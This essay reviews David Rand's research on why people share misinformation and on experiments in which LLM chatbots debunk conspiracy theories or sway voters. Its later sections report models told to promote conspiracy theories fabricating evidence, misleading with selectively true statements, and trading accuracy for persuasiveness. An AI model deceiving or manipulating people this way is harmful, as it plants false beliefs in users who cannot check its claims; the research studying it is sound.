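# David G. Rand on generative AI, misinformation and the "post-truth" narrative

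## What is the "post-truth" story, and why does Rand doubt it?

David G. Rand is a professor of information science, marketing and psychology at Cornell University and previously taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For about a decade, he and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook have studied why people believe and share false claims, and what changes their minds.

Much of that work concerns misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose. It became a prominent subject in 2016, when invented news stories reached huge audiences on social media around the US presidential election and the Brexit referendum. Some were so outlandish (in one, Hillary Clinton ran a child sex ring out of a pizza shop) that it was hard to imagine many people believing them. One popular explanation, which Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019)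 attribute to both scholars and the press in *Understanding and reducing the spread of misinformation online*, is that people no longer place much value on accuracy. This is the post-truth narrative, the claim that identity and emotion now shape public belief so strongly that facts hardly matter. Martel (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, gives the academic version, in which growing polarization has led people to actively disregard accuracy in pursuit of partisan goals.

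Generative AI has made the post-truth story more alarming. Large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on text that power chatbots, can produce persuasive political arguments in any quantity at very little cost. The worry is that if people already prefer congenial claims to true ones, they will readily believe falsehoods tailored to them, and corrections won't change their minds. Rand mainly disputes the premise about what people prefer, rather than the one about what the technology can do.

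### The belief–sharing gap

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines from social media. Half were true and half invented; half favored Democrats and half Republicans. A random half of the participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it.

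The people judging accuracy called true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, while a headline's fit with their own party made a difference of only 10.1 points. Among the people deciding what to share, truth made a difference of 5.9 points and party fit made a difference of 19.3. One false headline reported the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans thought it accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it.

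People tell true from false much better when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share. On its own, this belief–sharing gap fits the post-truth narrative quite well, as Pennycook and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. Perhaps people know what is false and share it anyway because it helps their side.

Rand thinks that most people who share false news forget to ask whether it is true. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs* (2024), he pointed out that a typical feed is mostly baby pictures, cat videos and memes, for which accuracy isn't relevant. News turns up occasionally, and like counts draw attention to what other people will enjoy. He admitted that he had once forgotten to ask, too. He retweeted something too good to pass up, and a couple of hours later a colleague asked whether it was real.

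Participants' own answers slightly support this reading. When the researchers asked how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important", and just 7.9% answered "not at all". But that is easy to say in a survey, and even the participants who called accuracy very or extremely important were willing, on average, to share 27.7% of the false headlines they saw.

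### Accuracy prompts

A stronger test uses an accuracy prompt, a brief reminder to consider whether something is true before sharing it. The reminder should make people choosier if they shared falsehoods because they were distracted, but it should have no effect on people who share them knowingly, since they learn nothing from it.

In two experiments in the 2021 paper, with 727 and 780 participants, Pennycook and colleagues asked the treatment group to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly as a pretest for another study. Everyone then saw 24 headlines and said how likely they would be to share each one on Facebook. The prompt made people less willing to share false headlines and had no measurable effect on their willingness to share true ones. The gap in willingness to share true and false headlines was 2.0 times as large as in the control group in one experiment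 and 2.4 times as large in the other. The drop was steepest for the headlines that people in a separate pretest had found least plausible, which is consistent with the prompt leading participants to consult beliefs they already had. In a further experiment with 1,268 people, rating how funny a headline was had no effect, so the accuracy prompt did not work merely by making people rate something.

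The researchers then tried to measure how much each cause contributes. They asked 710 people either to make sharing decisions as usual or to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding. Of the false headlines that people would ordinarily share, about 51% were no longer shared when participants judged accuracy first, which the researchers attributed to inattention. Another 33% were shared by participants who believed them, which is confusion. Only the remaining 16% fit the post-truth narrative, because participants shared them despite rating them false.

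The split is less certain than it looks, because the gap between inattention and confusion was not statistically significant and most of the false headlines were blatant. Confusion would presumably account for more of the sharing if the headlines were more plausible. It is also somewhat awkward to mark a headline false and then say you would share it, so the design may count a few knowing sharers as inattentive.

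The same team also ran an experiment outside of surveys, sending private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The message asked how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources they shared, as scored by fact-checkers, rose by 4.8% on the days when they would have tweeted.

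A much larger trial followed. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues, 2024) reports two sets of field experiments. On Facebook, a research team at Meta replaced an average of 3.2 ads per person with accuracy prompts over three weeks, for 33 million users. In the hour after the first prompt, users who had shared misinformation the week before were 2.6% less likely to share any, so about 974 of every 1,000 who would have shared some still did. The ads had no detectable effect on the 93.5% of users who had shared none that week. Over the full three weeks, the team detected no effect in either group.

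The Twitter experiments prompted users more persistently. They covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content, and the ad campaign showed them about three prompts a day for at least eight days. Sharing of low-quality content fell by 3.7% overall, and by an estimated 6.3% among the users the ads reached. The effect did not fade during the campaign. A fourth experiment, on less active users who had not recently shared such content, found no effect, and the pooled effect across all four experiments was not significant.

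### Do people accept correction?

Forgetting to consider accuracy is different from refusing to accept that a claim is false. If identity overrode facts, corrections should fail with people who distrust whoever issues them.

Rand and Cameron Martel tested this with fact-checkers' warning labels in 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, summarized in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Participants saw true and false headlines, and the treatment group saw warnings on most of the false ones. Compared with the control group, the labels reduced belief in the labeled false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among participants with low trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Distrust roughly halved the labels' effect on belief but didn't eliminate or reverse it. Martel and Rand suggest several reasons,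 including that some people may voice distrust of fact-checkers mainly to show which side they are on, and that others may accept a particular verdict while still suspecting bias in which headlines fact-checkers pick.

In September 2021, Rand, Ben Tappin and Adam Berinsky ran a harder test, involving party leaders. They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for their own party's candidate, Trump or Biden. Rand and Tappin describe the design in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*. Each person gave opinions on 5 of 24 policy issues after seeing their leader's position, an argument with evidence against that position, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence.

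Learning the leader's position moved people toward it. The opposing argument also moved them, and by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. They seemed to add the two together as separate pieces of evidence. Rand had expected otherwise. He told Halber, in *Study: Voters are open to messages that go against their party doctrine*, that the result was "a much more optimistic take on human reasoning" than the general mood. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed the main results. But the test was easier than real politics, because participants saw their leader's position without the talking points that partisan media usually supply with it, as MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes. The study also measured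 opinions about policy, where there may be no fact to deny.

### When confirmation bias is rational

People more readily accept claims that match what they already think, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an interview on the Scaling Laws podcast, Rand argued that a perfectly rational truth-seeker would often do the same, even though this tendency looks like good evidence for the post-truth narrative. Anyone who hears a claim has to judge the claim and its source together. If a man in a tinfoil hat says that aliens abducted him, it is more likely that he is a crank than that aliens exist, and a listener can conclude this without wanting to disbelieve in aliens.

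Rand gives no figures, but some invented ones show how it works. Suppose there are two kinds of source. A reliable source asserts a certain claim only if it is true (and always does so then), while a crank asserts it regardless. A listener is 90% confident that the source is reliable and gives the claim a 1% chance of being true. Imagine 1,000 such situations:

- The claim is true in 10 of them, and the source asserts it in all 10.
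- It is false in the other 990. Reliable sources keep quiet, and the cranks, a tenth of the total, assert it in 99.

So the listener hears the claim 109 times, and it is true in 10 of them. Belief in the claim should therefore rise from 1% to about 9%. The speaker is a reliable source in only 9 of the 109 cases, so trust in the speaker should fall from 90% to about 8%.

Now suppose another listener trusts the same source equally but thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true. Of 1,000 cases, the claim is true in 500 and false in 500, and cranks assert it in 50 of the false ones. Belief should rise to 500 out of 550, or about 91%, and trust should fall only to 450 out of 550, or about 82%. Both listeners heard the same words and responded rationally, but this one is nearly convinced while the first thinks the speaker is a crank. The man in the tinfoil hat starts with far less trust. If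 a listener's trust in him is 10%, a belief of 1% rises to just 1.1%.

When Republicans and Democrats in an experiment react differently to the same message, the cause may be loyalty or different prior beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common experimental designs cannot distinguish the two, because the treatment changes other things along with political motivation. The calculation doesn't show that partisans are rational, and it takes as given their starting beliefs, which loyalty may have shaped.

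### The case for motivated reasoning

Rand's opponents say that political identity shapes what people believe. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define motivated reasoning as the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, defends the view that support for a party pushes people toward beliefs that flatter it. The incentives make this plausible, since a single voter loses almost nothing by being wrong about tariffs or crime but may lose friends and standing by breaking with the group. On this view, a person can sincerely rate a false headline as true, and a reminder about accuracy won't help because identity has already shaped the belief.

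The small effects of accuracy prompts fit this picture, as does some of the research on correction. In *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*, Duke describes a preprint she wrote with Diego Reinero, Jay Van Bavel and others, which found that fact-checks usually improved beliefs, but by too little to overcome partisanship, and sometimes backfired. The simple calculation above can explain why people discount a fact-checker from the other party, but it can't explain a backfire, because in that model hearing a claim never makes it less believable. To explain backfires, the model would have to include sources that tend to assert the opposite of the truth, which is perhaps how some partisans see the other side.

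Critics also doubted that prompts worked on Republicans at all, so Van Bavel, Steve Rathje and Sander van der Linden analyzed the data jointly with Rand, Pennycook and Martel in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024). Across 21 studies with 27,828 participants, prompts improved Republicans' sharing in all 70 statistical models. However, the size of the effect did depend on party for the single-headline prompt. In the 2021 experiments, it had been about half as large for Republicans as for Democrats.

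*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes two Twitter/X campaigns that targeted 967,640 users with videos warning about emotional manipulation. The campaigns had no measurable effect, though they did not test accuracy prompts, and Twitter's imprecise ad targeting probably spoiled the data. The paper also reports that analyzing one hour, six hours or a day could produce significant effects in opposite directions, which is another reason for caution about the Facebook result, since it rests on a one-hour window.

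Rand and his co-authors reply that a few percent is what online ads usually achieve. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues cite a median gain of 5% in purchases and similar outcomes across more than 600 Facebook advertising experiments. The estimate is also smaller because many users scroll past an ad and the measures of misinformation are crude. In surveys, where everyone sees the prompt, sharing of false claims typically falls by 9–10%. Small individual changes can also add up, since a post that one person doesn't share never reaches that person's followers. Rand concedes the point about people who sincerely believe a falsehood. He said on the Scaling Laws podcast that prompts help only to the extent that people's beliefs are correct.

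This is a fair defense of the prompts, but it does little to settle the dispute about belief. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) argue that reason is not "even typically, held captive by our partisan biases", and the label and party-leader studies support that better than any ad campaign does. Even there, Rand told Hendrix, contrary evidence doesn't usually change beliefs by much. Identity may limit the change, or the evidence people ordinarily see may be too generic to address their actual reasons. Rand, Pennycook and Thomas Costello explored the second possibility in 2024 by having an LLM argue with people who believed conspiracy theories.

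## Can a chatbot's evidence change firmly held beliefs?

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret, malevolent work of powerful people. Psychologists long treated belief in such theories as the standard example of a belief that evidence can't change. They argued that the theories satisfy a need, such as feeling in control or special, and that people ignore whatever contradicts what they want to believe. That made conspiracy theories a good test of the post-truth narrative for Rand, Costello and Pennycook. If evidence could change even these beliefs, it would be hard to maintain that facts hardly matter.

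Rand and his colleagues suspected a more mundane explanation for past failures to change believers' minds. In MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), Rand said that perhaps "people simply hadn't been exposed to compelling evidence disproving their theories". Believers often know a lot about their theory and believe it for different reasons, so a general rebuttal tends to miss a particular person's reasons.

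Later data show how varied believers' reasons are. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues collected the claims that 112 people made in support of one theory, that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the US population. About 60% of the claims came from only one person each. Few people could prepare for all of them, but an LLM can draw on what people have written about almost any theory and answer a believer's reasons one by one.

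### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory in their own words, along with the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the most capable AI models available, condensed the description into a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100.

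Participants then had a three-round conversation with the chatbot, which lasted 8.4 minutes on average. In the treatment group, the researchers gave the chatbot each participant's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the theory. The control group talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

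People who think that insiders carried out the 9/11 attacks often argue that burning jet fuel can't melt steel. Rand explained to The Wall Street Journal that a building can collapse without its steel melting, because steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, and the fires in the towers were that hot. A believer who has only been told that the official account is correct has never heard an answer to the jet fuel argument.

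Other conversations relied less on hard facts. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) printed one with a participant who thought that aliens had visited a Miami mall. The participant asked why else every police officer in the city would turn up for a fight among juveniles. The chatbot replied that police often send many officers in case things escalate, and that the "alien" on video could be a costume or a reflection. The participant then asked why the place was so lit up, and why nobody was arrested when a photo showed a figure surrounded by police. The chatbot suggested that officers use bright lights to see, and that they might have briefly detained someone and let them go. The participant agreed that it was perhaps "just an overblown altercation", and their belief fell from 78 to 12. Much of what the chatbot said was speculation about the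 police's actions, so "evidence" in these experiments includes plausible alternative explanations as well as established facts.

Average belief fell by about 20% in the treatment groups and by 1–3% in the control groups. On the 100-point scale, the treatment lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted those participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change from their belief just after the conversation. The treatment group also became slightly less inclined to believe 15 other conspiracy theories.

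A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the chatbot made in example conversations on the main types of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not significantly reduce belief in these, but there were too few cases for a precise estimate.

### Why did it work?

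Besides offering evidence, a chatbot is polite and patient, and it may seem neutral. Duke, whose work on fact-checks came up earlier, suggested in a column quoted in Nautilus that participants were more open-minded because they weren't arguing with a human.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such explanations by changing one thing at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants. The table shows how far average belief fell in the standard version and in five of the variations.

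| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard debunking) | 10.9 |
| The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| The chatbot had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot had to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants thought they were having a debate | 11.9 |

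Only the ban on evidence clearly changed how much belief fell. Under it, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. When told to inform rather than persuade, the chatbot did much less to build rapport, but belief fell as much as before.

A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether conversation was necessary. A single message that addressed the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

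In the first experiment, each of these comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so rapport or apparent neutrality may still contribute something. The ban also removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so it shows that people respond to some combination of these, but not how much the facts contribute by themselves.

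In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, which made no detectable difference to how far belief fell. In comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly referred to a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The result suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine they take to be impartial.

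A team without Rand or his usual co-authors got a different answer. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and had them discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. When participants knew they were talking to an AI, the chatbot lowered belief by 7.9 points more than a control chat did. When they thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, the difference was 13.8 points, although the chatbot had the same instructions. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted the cover story, which may have left a more trusting group.

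This independently confirms that debunking works, and it is evidence against the idea that people simply defer to machines. But it also suggests that the messenger can matter a good deal. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also supports this, reporting that people rated a chatbot less persuasive when it seemed politically biased.

### Antisemitism, election denial and breaking news

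Beliefs tied to prejudice or party should be harder to change if identity protects them. Rabb and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to try to debunk such beliefs among 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Belief fell 13.1 points more than in a control group, an effect about as large as in the 2024 experiments. The effect was smaller among participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories generally.

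The experiment also addressed the worry that participants lower their ratings to please the researchers. A third group was told that an AI had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory, but was given no counterarguments. This made the desired answer obvious, yet belief fell 9.3 points more in the debunking group than in the third group.

The effect was less durable than in 2024, with about half of it left after a month, largely because belief in the control group had also fallen. Most people who had talked to the debunking chatbot hadn't gone back to their old views. The group's average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and had risen only to 70.3 a month later.

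Election denial is closer to ordinary partisan conflict. Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the chatbot tailored its arguments to the participant's information and another to their values. Both reduced belief more than a control chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and neither worked significantly better than the other. Belief fell most among the strongest deniers, whose belief also had the furthest to fall.

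All of these theories were old enough that an LLM could draw on detailed rebuttals people had already written. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested theories that were only days old. They recruited 472 believers after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and 1,042 after the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Debunking lowered belief by 7.0 points more than a control chat did in the Trump experiment and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment.

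Some participants instead read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event. Compared with the control chat, the list reduced belief by only about one point in each experiment. This fits the idea that evidence has to address a person's own reasons, but it complicates the simple slogan that facts matter. The Trump conversations complicate it further because so little was known about the gunman that the chatbot relied less on facts and reasoning than it had with older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. People with a new theory may also have had little evidence of their own to defend.

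The model may also lack information about recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, seven of them with believers in the main analysis, the chatbot wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The 2024 fact-check is therefore a poor guide to the chatbot's accuracy on breaking news.

The researchers also asked whether debunking one theory makes people more skeptical of the next. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, 270 believers from the first experiment answered a follow-up survey. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that most people would never learn the truth. The researchers did not replicate this result in the larger Kirk follow-up, which asked 872 believers about a deadly attack on a Michigan church. Conspiracy beliefs about the attack were 0.5 points lower in the debunking group, a difference indistinguishable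 from zero. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

### Are conspiracy theories a fair test?

The participants in the 2024 experiments were mostly paid survey-takers, and Costello and colleagues acknowledged that people who are active in conspiracy groups might be harder to persuade. An additional experiment recruited through a survey company whose respondents are less attentive and mostly take non-academic surveys, and the effect was still 11 points. In the 2026 experiments, people signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, and relatively few left when they found out. That makes it less likely that the studies attracted only open-minded believers, but it doesn't show whether committed activists can be persuaded.

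A 20% fall also leaves four-fifths of the belief in place, and nearly three-quarters of the treatment group in the first 2024 experiment ended at or above the midpoint. But a rational listener who only partly trusts a source should move only partway, as in the calculation in the previous section, and eight minutes is not long to argue against a belief that someone may have held for years. People who trusted AI more did change their minds more. We therefore can't tell from the size of the change whether people were being stubborn or reasonably cautious.

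Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, objected in Nautilus that he would not expect information alone to have a large and robust effect on beliefs that tie people to their families, religions or political groups. The evidence partly supports him. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was only 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Social ties may also make a belief harder to change, but in the second 2026 experiment, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group among the quarter of participants whose friends and family were most likely to share the theory.

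Results for conspiracy theories may not generalize to other firmly held beliefs. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence", because most are highly implausible and the truth makes more sense once people hear it. In this respect they may be among the easiest beliefs to change, though psychologists had thought they were the hardest. Boissin and colleagues also tried debunking other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, and belief in those fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. The comparison isn't clean, because the other group included only people who hadn't named a conspiracy theory.

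Rand replies that the method also works on other subjects. He told Nieman Lab that his team had GPT-4 explain structural racism to Republicans, and that it worked "pretty much as well" as the debunking chatbot, though he gave no figures. I think a better reply is that a theory's implausibility can count against it only if believers are willing to consider the evidence. The strong version of the post-truth narrative says that they aren't, so experiments on easy targets are enough to refute it. Those experiments are much less useful for predicting what evidence would do in a political dispute where each side has some good arguments.

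## Does AI persuade as well for falsehood as for truth?

In 2024, Rand told Hendrix that a general theme of his research was that "facts matter". If so, chatbots might be more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, because true claims usually have more good evidence behind them. The debunking experiments couldn't test this, since their chatbot nearly always argued for the truth.

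*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which Rand co-wrote, sets out three possibilities. There may be a truth advantage, with true claims persuading better than false ones when a chatbot argues equally hard for both. False claims may persuade just as well if the same kinds of argument work for either side. They may even persuade better, because a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

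### Chatbots as campaigners

On the same day in December 2025, Nature and Science each published a paper on political persuasion with Rand as a senior author. In the Nature study, led by Hause Lin of MIT, voters wrote about the issue that mattered most to them and then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. They knew it was an AI, but not that the researchers had randomly chosen which candidate it would promote.

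*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 US election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

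Rand translated this into votes in Research Matters' *David Rand on how AI shapes our choices*. Of the Americans who hadn't planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate, about 1 in 25 said afterwards that they would. In Canada and Poland, the figure was closer to 1 in 10. He guessed that Americans had already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Trump and Harris, which would also explain why less politically engaged voters moved more. But the three countries differ in too many ways to be sure. About a third of the US effect remained five weeks later, at the height of the campaign.

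When the researchers also forbade the chatbot to use facts, its persuasive power fell by more than half, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. The ban on evidence in the conspiracy experiments had a similar effect. In Poland, the team tried forbidding the chatbot to tailor its arguments to the individual, but this made no difference.

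The chatbots persuaded people with mostly accurate claims, but in all three countries the ones promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay factual.

Newer models are persuasive too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

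### More claims, more errors

In the Science study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs, and randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Several came from psychology, such as telling stories or "moral reframing", presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds.

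The most successful strategy was to provide lots of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while an instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Moral reframing did worse than that instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

This supports Rand in the dispute over motivated reasoning. If identity largely determined what people accept, appeals to their values should have persuaded them more than a large number of facts did. But the chatbots may just have been bad at moral reframing.

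The study also found that settings that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other strategies. The same instruction raised the number of checkable claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. A typical participant would therefore have seen roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

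Rand doesn't think the chatbots were persuasive because of their falsehoods. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He explained that when a chatbot has to keep supplying facts, it eventually runs out of good ones.

The data mostly support his view. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. But this was a weak test of lying, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

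More persuasive models are sometimes also more accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But accuracy was lower when the researchers tried to maximize persuasion. They estimated that combining the most effective settings would produce a 26.1-point shift among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, 30% of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

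All of this makes sense if people respond to what looks like a fact. In the earlier calculation about trust, the listener with no prior leaning knew only that the source had asserted the claim, so they would end up about 91% sure of it whether or not it was true. A falsehood is less persuasive only if it conflicts with something the listener knows or makes them trust the source less. Few people can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat, so someone can care about the truth, weigh evidence sensibly and still end up believing something false.

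### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test of whether truth has an advantage than elections and policy disputes, where neither side is simply true. In four experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. Half talked to a chatbot that argued against the theory, and the other half talked to one that argued for it, which the researchers call "bunking".

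The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they required it to argue using only accurate claims (a truth constraint). The fourth tested four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief for GPT-4o and three of the newer models.

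| Model | Bunking (points out of 100) | Debunking (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the truth constraint, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. One participant started 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. After the chatbot told them about supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests of the air, their confidence rose to 99%.

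This result is worse for truth than those of the election studies. Rand had told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are especially vulnerable to evidence, so a truth advantage should have been easy to find here. The design may have helped the bunking chatbot, because participants chose theories they already found partly credible, and some of these, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, are not clearly false. The experiments also did not test whether a chatbot could win over a firm skeptic, because all the participants began uncertain.

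The fourth of the newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Of the claims it made for the theories, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Of those three, Claude had the lowest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is consistent with Rand's view that lies have no special power to persuade.

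GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results are a poor guide to how any company's current chatbot would respond.

It is unclear which kind of chatbot people preferred. In the first two experiments, participants thought the bunking chatbot made stronger arguments, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking chatbot got better ratings. The paper's discussion emphasizes the first finding and doesn't explain the second.

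### Misleading people with true statements

The truth constraint cut the effect of bunking by more than half and barely affected debunking. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the bunking conversations the model didn't make the case for the theory as instructed, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

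When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as the unconstrained version. That figure is only approximate because it compares two separate experiments, and participants in the second were about 11 years younger on average. Within the truth-constrained experiment, where each person was randomly assigned a chatbot, debunking was clearly more effective than bunking.

The truth-constrained chatbot could still palter, which means misleading people with statements that are each true. Fact-checking the statements one by one would not catch this. For example, the assassination of John F. Kennedy was a common choice among the participants. A chatbot could accurately say that Lee Harvey Oswald had lived in the Soviet Union, that Jack Ruby shot him before he could stand trial, and that a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy. It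 could leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a panel of scientists later rejected the committee's analysis of that recording.

Much of the chatbot's persuasive effect seems to have come from paltering, even when it was free to lie. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims. In these, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly its average across all bunking conversations.

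Rand had found the same problem on Facebook in a 2024 Science paper with Jennifer Allen and Duncan Watts, which estimated how links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced willingness more per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged stories, including accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, reduced it far more overall because their audience was much larger. A report that a healthy person died soon after a vaccination can be true and still leave readers with an exaggerated idea of the risk.

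Rand still thinks that people respond to evidence, but he can take less comfort from that than he once did. He told Research Matters that "you can be very misleading using only accurate information", and the 2026 paper calls AI persuasion "truth-blind from the receiver's side".

### Where truth did better

Bunking and debunking changed beliefs by similar amounts on average, but debunking produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of the bunking group. Bunking tended to persuade people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking more often led them to abandon it. The same pattern appeared with the newer models.

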